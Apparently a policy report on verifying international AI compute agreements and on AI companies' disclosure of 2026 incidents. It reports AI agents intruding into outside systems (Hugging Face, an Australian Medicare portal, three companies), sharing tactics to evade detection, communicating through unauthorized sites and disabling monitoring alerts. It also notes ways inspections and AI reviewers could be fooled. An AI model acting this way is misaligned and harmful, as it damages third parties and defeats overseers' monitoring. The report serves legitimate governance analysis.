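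Baker and colleagues divided the inspectors' job into four questions:

- Did the company do the computing it declared?
- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did the declared data centres do any other large jobs?
- Are there any undeclared data centres?

A party that wants to cheat will exploit whichever of the four questions inspectors are worst at answering, so excellent checks on three of them achieve little if the check on the fourth is weak.

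The time estimates below come from Scher and Thiergart, who made them in November 2024 on the assumption that governments strongly supported the work.

| Method | What the inspector learns | What could leak | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring chips | Who owns them and where they are | Targets for a military attack; the size of a company's plans | Less than a year for a registry |
| Counting chips on site | Whether the declared chips are there | The building's layout and equipment | Less than a year |
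| Limiting or measuring what chips do | Whether they could be training a large model | Little from power readings, much more from network traffic | Possible soon for limits on communication; most sensors and taps need development |
| Confidential checks of workloads | Whether a declared run took place, or a model passed a test | Weights, data and code, if the security fails | One to four years to prove that the tested model is the one in use |
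| Staff interviews | Whether employees' accounts agree | Methods that an employee can explain aloud | Less than a year |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees know about | Anything else those employees know | Less than a year |
| AI reviewers | A verdict | Very little, unless someone subverts the reviewer | One to four years |

The methods closest to ready mostly involve inspecting data centres in person or interviewing staff, while those designed to reveal the least to inspectors need more research. Scher and Thiergart thought physical access could often substitute for missing technology. This would help a government that needs an agreement quickly, but an early agreement would expose more information than a later one.

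### Declaring and counting chips

Companies would start by declaring which chips they own and what they use them for. Baker and colleagues considered the list of chips owned less sensitive. An enemy could use a list of data centres to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk. A full declaration of use would contain the weights, training data and code, so Baker and colleagues would let inspectors test that material only through technology that prevents them from reading or copying it.

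To check the ownership list, inspectors would visit the declared sites and compare a random sample of chips with their registered serial numbers. If a company had secretly moved 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, a random check of 300 would find at least one missing about 95% of the time. Cameras and guarded exits could then make sure no chips left between visits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously.

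Inspectors counting chips at a data centre could also learn about a military installation if the two share a site. Scher and Thiergart recommended building AI data centres apart from military facilities and other computing, so that a country could admit inspectors to the data centres without exposing the rest.

Undeclared chips are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and concluded that finding hidden chips would be the first part of verification to fail as dangerous models come to need less compute. They cited estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some unknown. Its survey of large data centres located only 15% of all chips, though it did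 not look for smaller sites.

Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. If 10,000 chips each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, they would take 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Satellites would be almost useless for enforcing the MIRI draft's limit of 16 chips outside monitored facilities.

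New chips are much easier to track. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only one, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its data centre, and would then have to search for hidden chips mainly when a country joined. Scher and Thiergart preferred this to looking for secret buildings, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites.

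### A worked example: 100,000 chips for 145 days

Suppose a developer declares a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips. Each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the maximum speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. The developer says the chips averaged 40% of this speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

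5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days

An inspector can test a developer's claim about how much training it did without seeing the model. The inspector can use serial numbers to confirm how many chips there are and electricity records to check how long they ran. Even at full speed, the declared run would take 58 days on these chips. If the records show only 50 days of heavy use, the developer either did less training than it declared or used chips elsewhere.

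The inspector can also use the same figures to catch a developer that declares too little. If the developer ran all the chips for 145 days but declared only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, it would be claiming to have used 4% of their capacity. Hardly any company would leave such expensive equipment mostly idle, so the inspector would have good reason to ask what else the developer was running.

The inspector cannot confirm the 40% utilization from chip counts and time alone. Each percentage point represents about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations over the 145 days, which is more than the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A developer that really achieved 45% could therefore hide a second run six times that threshold. It could also switch to 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast on an H100, finish the declared run in half the time and use the chips for something else. The inspector would have to know the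 numerical precision and measure how efficiently the developer's code runs.

A rival that obtained the declaration would learn that the run needs about 348 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $700 million at $2 each. If the rival achieved only 30% utilization on similar chips, the same run would take it 193 days, so it would know that its engineers had room to improve. If it also knew the start date, it could work out when the model would finish training and plan its own release around that.

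The declaration would reveal much less about the model's design. Under the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, the run could have trained a model with one trillion active parameters on 83 trillion tokens, or one with two trillion on 42 trillion. The declaration would not show which model was trained or what was in the data.

The developer could delay most of the commercial harm. Scher and Thiergart described a cryptographic escrow, in which a company commits to an encrypted record at the start and reveals parts of it later. The inspector would know that nobody had changed the figures. The company could release the start date and chip count after the model went on sale, when they would be worth less to a competitor. But an inspector enforcing a limit on training would want some of the figures before the run ended.

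### Watching what the chips do

One of Scher and Thiergart's most promising proposals would let inspectors check compliance without looking at the model. Chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips running a model to answer questions need to receive and send only text. A data centre could therefore group its chips into pods of 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods, and inspectors would check the cables and switches.

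Scher and Thiergart compared the bandwidth needed for training and for answering questions, using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as an example. Training it across several pods in the usual way means sending about 131 gigabytes a second in and out of each pod. The text for answering questions takes about 85 kilobytes a second, roughly 1.5 million times less. A bandwidth limit between these two figures would drastically slow training but still let the chips serve customers.

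Better training methods would narrow the gap. Scher and Thiergart considered a developer that exchanged 100 times less data, 100 times less often. It would need only about 13 megabytes a second, around 150 times as much as the text. A limit could still be set between the two, but a much smaller mistake could defeat it. The limit might also prevent permitted uses that involve images or video, and it would not reveal whether someone was using an existing model to plan cyberattacks.

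Power meters are another option. An inspector could review a company's code once, record how much power the chips draw while running it, and afterwards monitor only the power. The brief code review is the sensitive step, but without it a government could probably disguise training as ordinary use by slowing the training by 20%.

Devices that read the traffic between chips would reveal far more, and they would need either unencrypted data or the decryption key, which could make theft easier. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes the less intrusive option of placing such a device on the link between the data centre and the outside world. Its "Secure Gateway Device" would capture traffic for later checks that both sides could trust, but the design is still schematic.

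Any monitoring device could itself be a spying tool. Baker and colleagues suggested that all parties use the same simple, open design, take apart a random sample of the devices, and keep them off the internet. This would take time, because precise monitoring might need a device for every chip. Continuous monitoring of private business has precedents. Scher and colleagues defended their draft treaty by pointing out that American meat producers cannot slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site. Slaughterhouses have fewer secrets to protect, though, and are inspected by their own government.

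### Checking a model without handing it over

To confirm that a training run took place as declared, an inspector can repeat part of it. The developer keeps the code, the data and saved versions of the model. The inspector picks random segments of the run, runs them again on separate chips and compares the results. If they match, the developer probably did the work. However, it might have faked records of training that never happened, so the inspector would need further tests.

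The separate chips would have to be somewhere both sides trust. Baker and colleagues outlined an arrangement in which the inspector supplies and guards the computers, while the developer controls everything that leaves the room. The developer might search people on the way out and block radio signals. Only a short answer could come out, even if a lot of information went in.

Limiting replies to short answers protects the weights very well. A million yes-or-no answers amount to 125 kilobytes, while the Llama model above takes up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Smaller secrets are harder to protect this way, because a single yes-or-no answer could reveal whether a company trained on a particular dataset, and a competitor might pay a great deal to know that. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the questions as well as the length of the replies.

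The same caution applies to a data centre's outbound connection. A thief would need 75 days to copy the Llama model over a link that carried one megabit a second. Scher and Thiergart cited preliminary research suggesting that models can be compressed to about one bit per parameter. Copying would then take less than five days, though the thief might have to retrain the model to recover some of its quality.

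Chips can also help keep a test confidential. With a feature called Confidential Computing, the developer supplies an encrypted model, the inspector supplies encrypted questions, and the chip runs only a program that both have approved. The chip can also produce a digital fingerprint of the model, so the inspector can tell whether the developer later deploys the same one. But any change to the weights changes the fingerprint, and developers often adjust a model between outside testing and release.

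Current chips are probably not secure enough for rivals to rely on this. Baker and colleagues noted that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of such technology in 2024. Nvidia did not design its version to resist advanced physical attacks, but a government inspecting its rival would have to assume the rival could take a chip apart. Replacing four million H100s with safer chips might cost $120 billion, at $30,000 each. Separate checking devices would be cheaper, and engineers could design them for security instead of speed.

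Inspectors could test a model where it is, so verification does not require a company to send its weights abroad. Scher and Thiergart suggested keeping the weights inside the data centre where they were trained. Inspectors would then also know where to look for every running copy. But the security would have to stop the host government and the company's own staff from taking a copy out, which is harder than keeping outsiders out.

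### Staff and AI reviewers

People could reveal violations that machines miss. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. A company that trained a forbidden model would have to keep many contributors quiet or do the work with a small, carefully chosen group.

Inspectors could interview employees separately and look for contradictions. Scher and Thiergart wanted the interviews held on neutral ground, with guarantees of privacy and safety. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to an agreed list, which could reduce leaks. For example, an inspector might ask whether an employee worked on any training run missing from the declaration, but not how the algorithm works. However, knowing the questions in advance also makes it easier for a company to prepare its staff to lie.

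A whistleblower programme would let employees see some of what their employer had declared, so they could notice omissions. Baker and colleagues suggested regular meetings in person, because a government could block or watch other channels. They also raised financial rewards as a possibility, and Scher and Thiergart suggested offering asylum. An employee who is ready to report a violation may also be ready to reveal unrelated secrets, so the programme would need rules about what its officials may ask and keep. The programme will become less useful if AI takes over more of the research, since fewer people will know what a company is doing.

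An AI reviewer could in principle read all of a company's material while revealing almost none of it. It would examine the code, run its own tests, report whether the company had complied, and then lose its memory of the material. A human inspector can also design new tests after seeing the code but cannot erase their memory of it.

Both sides would have to trust the AI reviewer, and each would worry about who had trained it. A developer could also hide text in its code that manipulates the reviewer into approving it. AI systems have become much more capable since Scher and Thiergart made their estimate, but a reviewer would also have to behave as intended. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be taking part in a test, and few governments would give such a system free access to a rival's best model.

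A verdict without an explanation would also be hard to challenge. If the reviewer found a violation, the accused company would want to know why, but a full explanation could expose the secrets the method was meant to protect. Baker and colleagues proposed responding to doubtful findings in stages: a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, and eventually a temporary shutdown of the chips. An honest company would then reveal more only when something looked wrong.

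### Chemical plants and drug laboratories

Two earlier agreements show how much industry's attitude can vary. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires ordinary chemical plants to declare certain activities and admit international inspectors. The American chemical industry helped shape it. Its main trade association advised negotiators, and companies opened plants for trial inspections so both sides could see what inspectors needed and what they could do without.

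Under the convention's confidentiality annex, the inspecting organisation should request only the information it needs and limit who can see it. When another country demands an inspection, a plant may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and log off its computers, but it must still try to show that it is complying. Inspectors can also set their instruments to report only chemicals relevant to the convention, much as an AI reviewer would report only a verdict.

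The industry also had commercial reasons to cooperate. The convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that haven't joined, so American producers could have lost exports if the United States had stayed out. The US law implementing the convention also allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, began without an inspection system. From 1995, governments negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. The American pharmaceutical industry opposed routine visits because it feared for its trade secrets. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Industry opposition was one reason for the rejection, but the government also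 wanted to protect its biodefence work.

AI chips resemble the chemical case. They are physical objects that a few companies make, a dangerous project needs many of them, and an inspector can count them without learning how a model works. Weights and algorithms are more like the biological case. One copied file is enough to run a model, just as a small sample of a microbe can be enough to grow more of it. The same data centre can also serve permitted and forbidden uses, just as equipment for making a vaccine can look much like equipment for making a weapon.

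An agreement that covered only chips could borrow much from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but one that required inspectors to judge what a model can do would face the objections drug companies raised. Trial inspections would show which of these objections are justified for AI. METR's embedded evaluators at Anthropic are an early trial of a kind, though Anthropic chose them and they work under a contract with it.

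### What developers will share with foreign bodies

Developers have been willing to give an allied government access for testing. The British institute examined Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety filters. It also worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology, on a pilot of confidential safety tests. According to Baker and colleagues, the pilot used some of the chip features described above. Neither example shows that the companies would accept inspectors from a rival country.

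OpenAI has proposed common ways of reporting test results and secure channels for reporting vulnerabilities. But the Frontier Model Forum's exchange still doesn't include governments, and Chinese rules limit what developers in China can tell foreigners about undisclosed flaws.

Companies are most cautious about weights. No American developer of closed models appears to have offered to deposit its weights with an international body, and Anthropic generally withholds even its models' architecture from METR. These companies may have less choice in Europe, where the Commission can demand access.

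Z.ai and other developers that publish their weights can hardly object on security grounds to foreign tests of their released models, because those weights are already public. They could still object to inspections of their unreleased models, training data and chips. Neither they nor the American developers appear to have said whether they would accept a check that revealed to a rival government only whether they had complied.

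## Do companies report serious incidents when no agreement obliges them?

Inspectors can check what a company declares, but they may never learn of an incident it does not report. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google entered other organisations' systems or took over parts of their websites. The companies have acknowledged all five cases below, some of them months afterwards, but only Anthropic told the public before anyone else did.

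### Five incidents and their dates

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told those affected | When it told a government | When the public learned | Who disclosed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Unknown | Unknown | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September, in the same email | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
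| Misconfigured tests (Anthropic) | From April | Late July, if not before | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Gemini test (Google) | May | Late July | Date unknown | Date unknown | 18 September | *The Wall Street Journal* |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | From May | Weeks before 4 September, according to Reuters' sources | Unknown | Unknown | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |

OpenAI was quickest to disclose in the Hugging Face case. It disclosed its part on 21 July, a day after discovering that its agents were probably responsible, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI agents hijack German website, share tactics to evade detection* (2026). But the incident was broader than the company first reported, because an agent had also compromised a customer of another firm, Modal Labs.

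The Google incidents happened during a test conducted by Irregular, a security firm that examines models for several developers. Irregular said it notified all the relevant laboratories in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Anthropic disclosed three breaches on 30 July (Anadolu Agency) and a fourth in September. Google confirmed three breaches only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them. *The Indian Express* noted that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot have also reported incidents months after they happened.

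Some of the delays can be calculated exactly, and others only as a range:

| Incident | From the event to the public | From the company's knowledge to its notice to those affected | From the company's knowledge to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 3 days after the attack ended; 8 days for OpenAI's role | Unknown | 1 day for OpenAI's role |
| Medicare portal | 97 days | At least 29 days | At least 43 days |
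| Anthropic's tests | 91 to 120 days for the earliest | Unknown | Ten days at most, if it first heard in late July |
| Gemini test | 110 to 140 days | Unknown | About seven weeks |
| German wiki | 96 to 126 days from the first activity | Unknown | Several weeks |

The missing dates matter as much as the long delays. The affected organisations had the most use for a warning, but in four of the five cases the public cannot tell how long they went without one.

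### Where 97 days went

The Medicare case is the best documented, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used them to reconstruct what happened. An internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending entered a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved some non-public data. Both sides say there is no evidence that it reached personal or patient records, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). (The 84 days in the title run from 18 June, which was still the date in the United States.)

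Of the 97 days between the breach and the prime minister's announcement, OpenAI took up to 54 to notice the breach and record it internally, and at least another 29 to tell Services Australia. The public learned of it 14 days later. A reporting deadline that starts when the company becomes aware of an incident, as the EU code's does, would have shortened only the delay in telling the agency. If OpenAI had reported within the code's five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, Services Australia would have known at least 24 days sooner. Noticing the breach sooner would have required better monitoring.

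The government was responsible for some of the last 14 days. OpenAI had emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency read the message for almost 36 hours. Officials rated the incident as low impact, and the prime minister's office heard about it only nine days after the email arrived. Meanwhile, the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. A breached organisation can have its own reasons to keep quiet, so telling the victim doesn't guarantee that anyone else will hear.

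OpenAI's confidential email was late, but more informative than its public account. In it, OpenAI also told the agency that its model had created a small test file on the server, which the public account apparently left out. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said that the model had written files there, Novaknown found nothing in the public account to corroborate it.

### The reasons companies gave

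OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He now thinks it is "better to inform even with partial information". That is probably right for warning a victim, who can check its own logs while the developer keeps investigating. A public announcement is riskier because early mistakes can spread and details can help other attackers.

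Google told the companies its model had entered and notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. But The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reported that Google felt the incidents did not require public disclosure. Its reason, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), was that it considered its safety checks to have worked as intended, because the model stopped in each case before doing further damage.

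The model's restraint is a good reason to consider the incidents less serious, but a weaker reason not to disclose them publicly, because the model had already entered three real companies' systems through an internet connection that the test was not supposed to have. Other developers could have learned from both the intrusions and the unintended connection. Google's decision also shows how voluntary reporting can leave the public uninformed even when a company deals properly with the affected organisations.

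The wiki case is more disputed. Researchers led by the safety group Nightingale found roughly 17,000 posts by agents on DSEwiki, a long-dormant site for German software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Two anonymous sources told Reuters that OpenAI had known for weeks. On 5 September, the day after the researchers published, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. Gizmodo asked OpenAI whether it had known before Reuters contacted it, but had received no reply when it published *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

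Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reported that OpenAI denied its legal team had discouraged an investigation and disputed an outside researcher's description of the activity as a hacking attempt. Even if OpenAI is right about the label, the site's moderator, who had been deleting the agents' pages since June, had a reason to want an explanation. Within a week, researchers had reported at least ten more sites that OpenAI's agents used in a similar way, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026).

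### How companies kept earlier promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which included sharing information about risks with governments and one another. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a rubric based on the commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. On the commitment to secure model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

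A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would also have scored zero. The study therefore measures whether outsiders can confirm that companies kept their promises, and a low score does not prove that a company broke one. The lack of public evidence is still a serious weakness for an international agreement that relies on reputation, because customers and governments can't reward good conduct they can't see.

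The Seoul commitments have produced documents, though often vague ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice from all twelve would have scored 52%, so companies could have closed much of the gap without new research. These scores measure the frameworks' quality, not whether companies follow them. At least one signatory, Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

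A dispute over Google's documentation shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company has broken such a promise. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests, until 16 April. People were using the model during those 22 days. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments, according to Time's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*. Google said it was honouring them, and it had described the March release as experimental. The Seoul text promises transparency but sets no deadline for publishing a model's test results, so neither side could cite one to settle the dispute.

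### What companies have disclosed voluntarily

The companies have also volunteered information that journalists and regulators seemed unlikely to find. On 26 August, 37 days after discovering its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published a detailed technical report. It conceded, in a passage quoted by Gizmodo, that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own reports the same day. With OpenAI's help, METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI would probably not have given that help if it had wanted only to limit the damage to its reputation.

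OpenAI then searched its older records for similar incidents. Information Age reported that the company was spending more than $500,000 a day on the review, using about 7,000 dedicated chips to process some 50 petabytes of data. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Kwon agreed with a suggestion at the inquiry that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not emailed the agency.

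This is the best evidence for voluntary reporting, yet it comes from the case in which OpenAI was slowest to report. A legal deadline would have made the company report sooner once it knew, but a duty to report only known incidents might not have made it search months of old records. Such a duty could even discourage a search, because the company would have to report whatever it found. Lawmakers would need to require monitoring as well.

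OpenAI learned of the Australian breaches while reviewing its training after the Hugging Face revelations, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Hugging Face had already made the attack public, and this episode doesn't show whether OpenAI would have carried out the same review without that exposure.

### OpenAI's reporting framework

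On 16 September, OpenAI published a voluntary procedure for future cases, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It had promised one after the wiki affair. Any employee may flag a suspected incident, and the safety and alignment teams then decide what to do with it. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, described three tracks:

| Track | Cases | Time to publication |
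|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Little further investigation needed | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | Some technical review needed | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex cases, generally those involving third parties | No fixed time |

An OpenAI employee who thinks the company's teams have wrongly kept an incident private can appeal to senior leadership. The company may issue a first notice before it finishes investigating, but security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. It says it will lean towards transparency when it is unsure how significant an incident is.

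The framework is a clear improvement on OpenAI's earlier practice, which the company called "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI released six incident reports with it. Based on the discovery dates that Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives for some of them, OpenAI took 38 days to publish an incident found on 9 August, 69 days for one found on 9 July, and 114 days for those found on 25 May. If the 12-business-day limit had run from discovery, OpenAI would have had to publish the August incident by 25 August.

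OpenAI set no timetable for publishing incidents in the third track, as Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* confirmed. The Hugging Face attack would have fallen under this track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), and the Medicare breach probably would have too, since it involved a third party. The incidents most likely to have harmed someone therefore have no publication deadline. OpenAI has some reason for this, because publishing details before a victim has repaired its systems could invite another attack. It could avoid the problem by setting a firm deadline for telling the victim privately and keeping the timing of the public report flexible. Kwon has since told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI will notify affected parties immediately, but that is also a voluntary promise.

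OpenAI has kept using the framework's form of disclosure. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that OpenAI published another incident report on 20 October, about agents that interfered with an internal monitoring system. That report listed no outside party, so it doesn't show how quickly OpenAI would disclose a case with a victim.

OpenAI alone decides which of its incidents to make public. It says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and it is working on ways to report incidents to the US government. Until those criteria and reporting methods exist, outsiders can check whether a published report is on time, but not whether OpenAI should have reported other incidents.

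### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September, five days after Albanese's announcement. The two-page text asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, as Infosecurity Magazine explained:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
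2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these and oversees the repairs.

Reports under the accord all go to people inside the company or working for it. The accord sets no duty to notify a regulator, a foreign government or the organisation whose systems an agent entered. If OpenAI had already been following the accord in June, the first layer might have prevented the Medicare breach or caught it sooner, and the board committee should have heard about the breach. OpenAI could still have waited until September to email Services Australia without violating the accord.

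An auditor might make concealment harder, because someone outside management would have seen the evidence, but that depends on the auditor's contract. METR can publish its findings about Anthropic without the company's approval, but the accord does not appear to require such terms. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. The signatories did agree to meet regularly on safety standards, and they accepted that the measures might eventually become law.

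### State laws and federal bills

State laws already require American developers to report some incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency-services office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Narrow definitions limit how much these laws help. Most of California's categories involve death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk, and none of the five incidents is known to have caused any of these. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

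Of the federal bills already described, the FRONTIER Act concerns independent assessment. The Banks–Schiff bill would protect companies that share warnings but would not require them to share. OpenAI's proposed duty to notify the victims of break-ins would go further.

That rule would cover the Hugging Face attack, and almost certainly the Anthropic and Google incidents. It would probably cover the Medicare breach, though the rule requires material access, and lawyers could dispute whether reading aggregate statistics and file names qualifies. It is doubtful that the rule would cover the German wiki incident, which OpenAI kept quiet until outsiders published it, because people can write on a wiki without getting past any security controls. The Next Web found the same problem with the EU code's categories. Lehane also supports federal reports of other serious incidents, which could include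 the wiki incident if Congress defined the term broadly enough.

Australia may act sooner than Congress. Its government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. OpenAI told an inquiry that it would welcome a reporting duty.

### Incidents nobody has reported

The five cases are not a fair sample of all incidents. They became well known partly because journalists, researchers or governments made them public, so they overstate how often others disclose an incident before the company does. If OpenAI's six reports of 16 September are included, companies were first in seven of eleven cases. But most of those six concerned a model's behaviour in training or on a task, with no outside organisation that would have been angry to learn of it late. Companies seem more willing to volunteer such cases than ones with a victim, although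 Anthropic's disclosure in July is an exception.

This evidence does not show what share of incidents companies report, because nobody knows how many there have been. OpenAI warns that its reports do not indicate how often misalignment occurs. A developer with no reported incidents may have safe models, may monitor them poorly, or may not disclose the incidents it finds. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites, but this is reassuring only to the extent that Anthropic searched as thoroughly as OpenAI did.

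Researchers could estimate the number of unseen incidents by the method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose a developer's own review finds 100 affected websites, and outside researchers searching separately find 20, of which 10 are also on the developer's list. If the developer found about half of all affected websites, as it did of the outsiders' sample, the true total is around 200. The estimate would be too low if both searches missed the same kinds of incident, and outsiders are bound to miss most break-ins to private systems, which, unlike the wiki posts, leave no public trace. Even this rough calculation requires the developer's full list. A regulator could demand that list in confidence, but no company has yet offered to publish one.

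Companies have disclosed a great deal without a legal duty, including a breach that its victim might never have noticed. But they chose whom to tell and when, and in three of these five cases at least several weeks passed between the company learning of an incident and any public account of it. Organisations that need a warning in time to protect themselves therefore cannot rely on voluntary disclosure.
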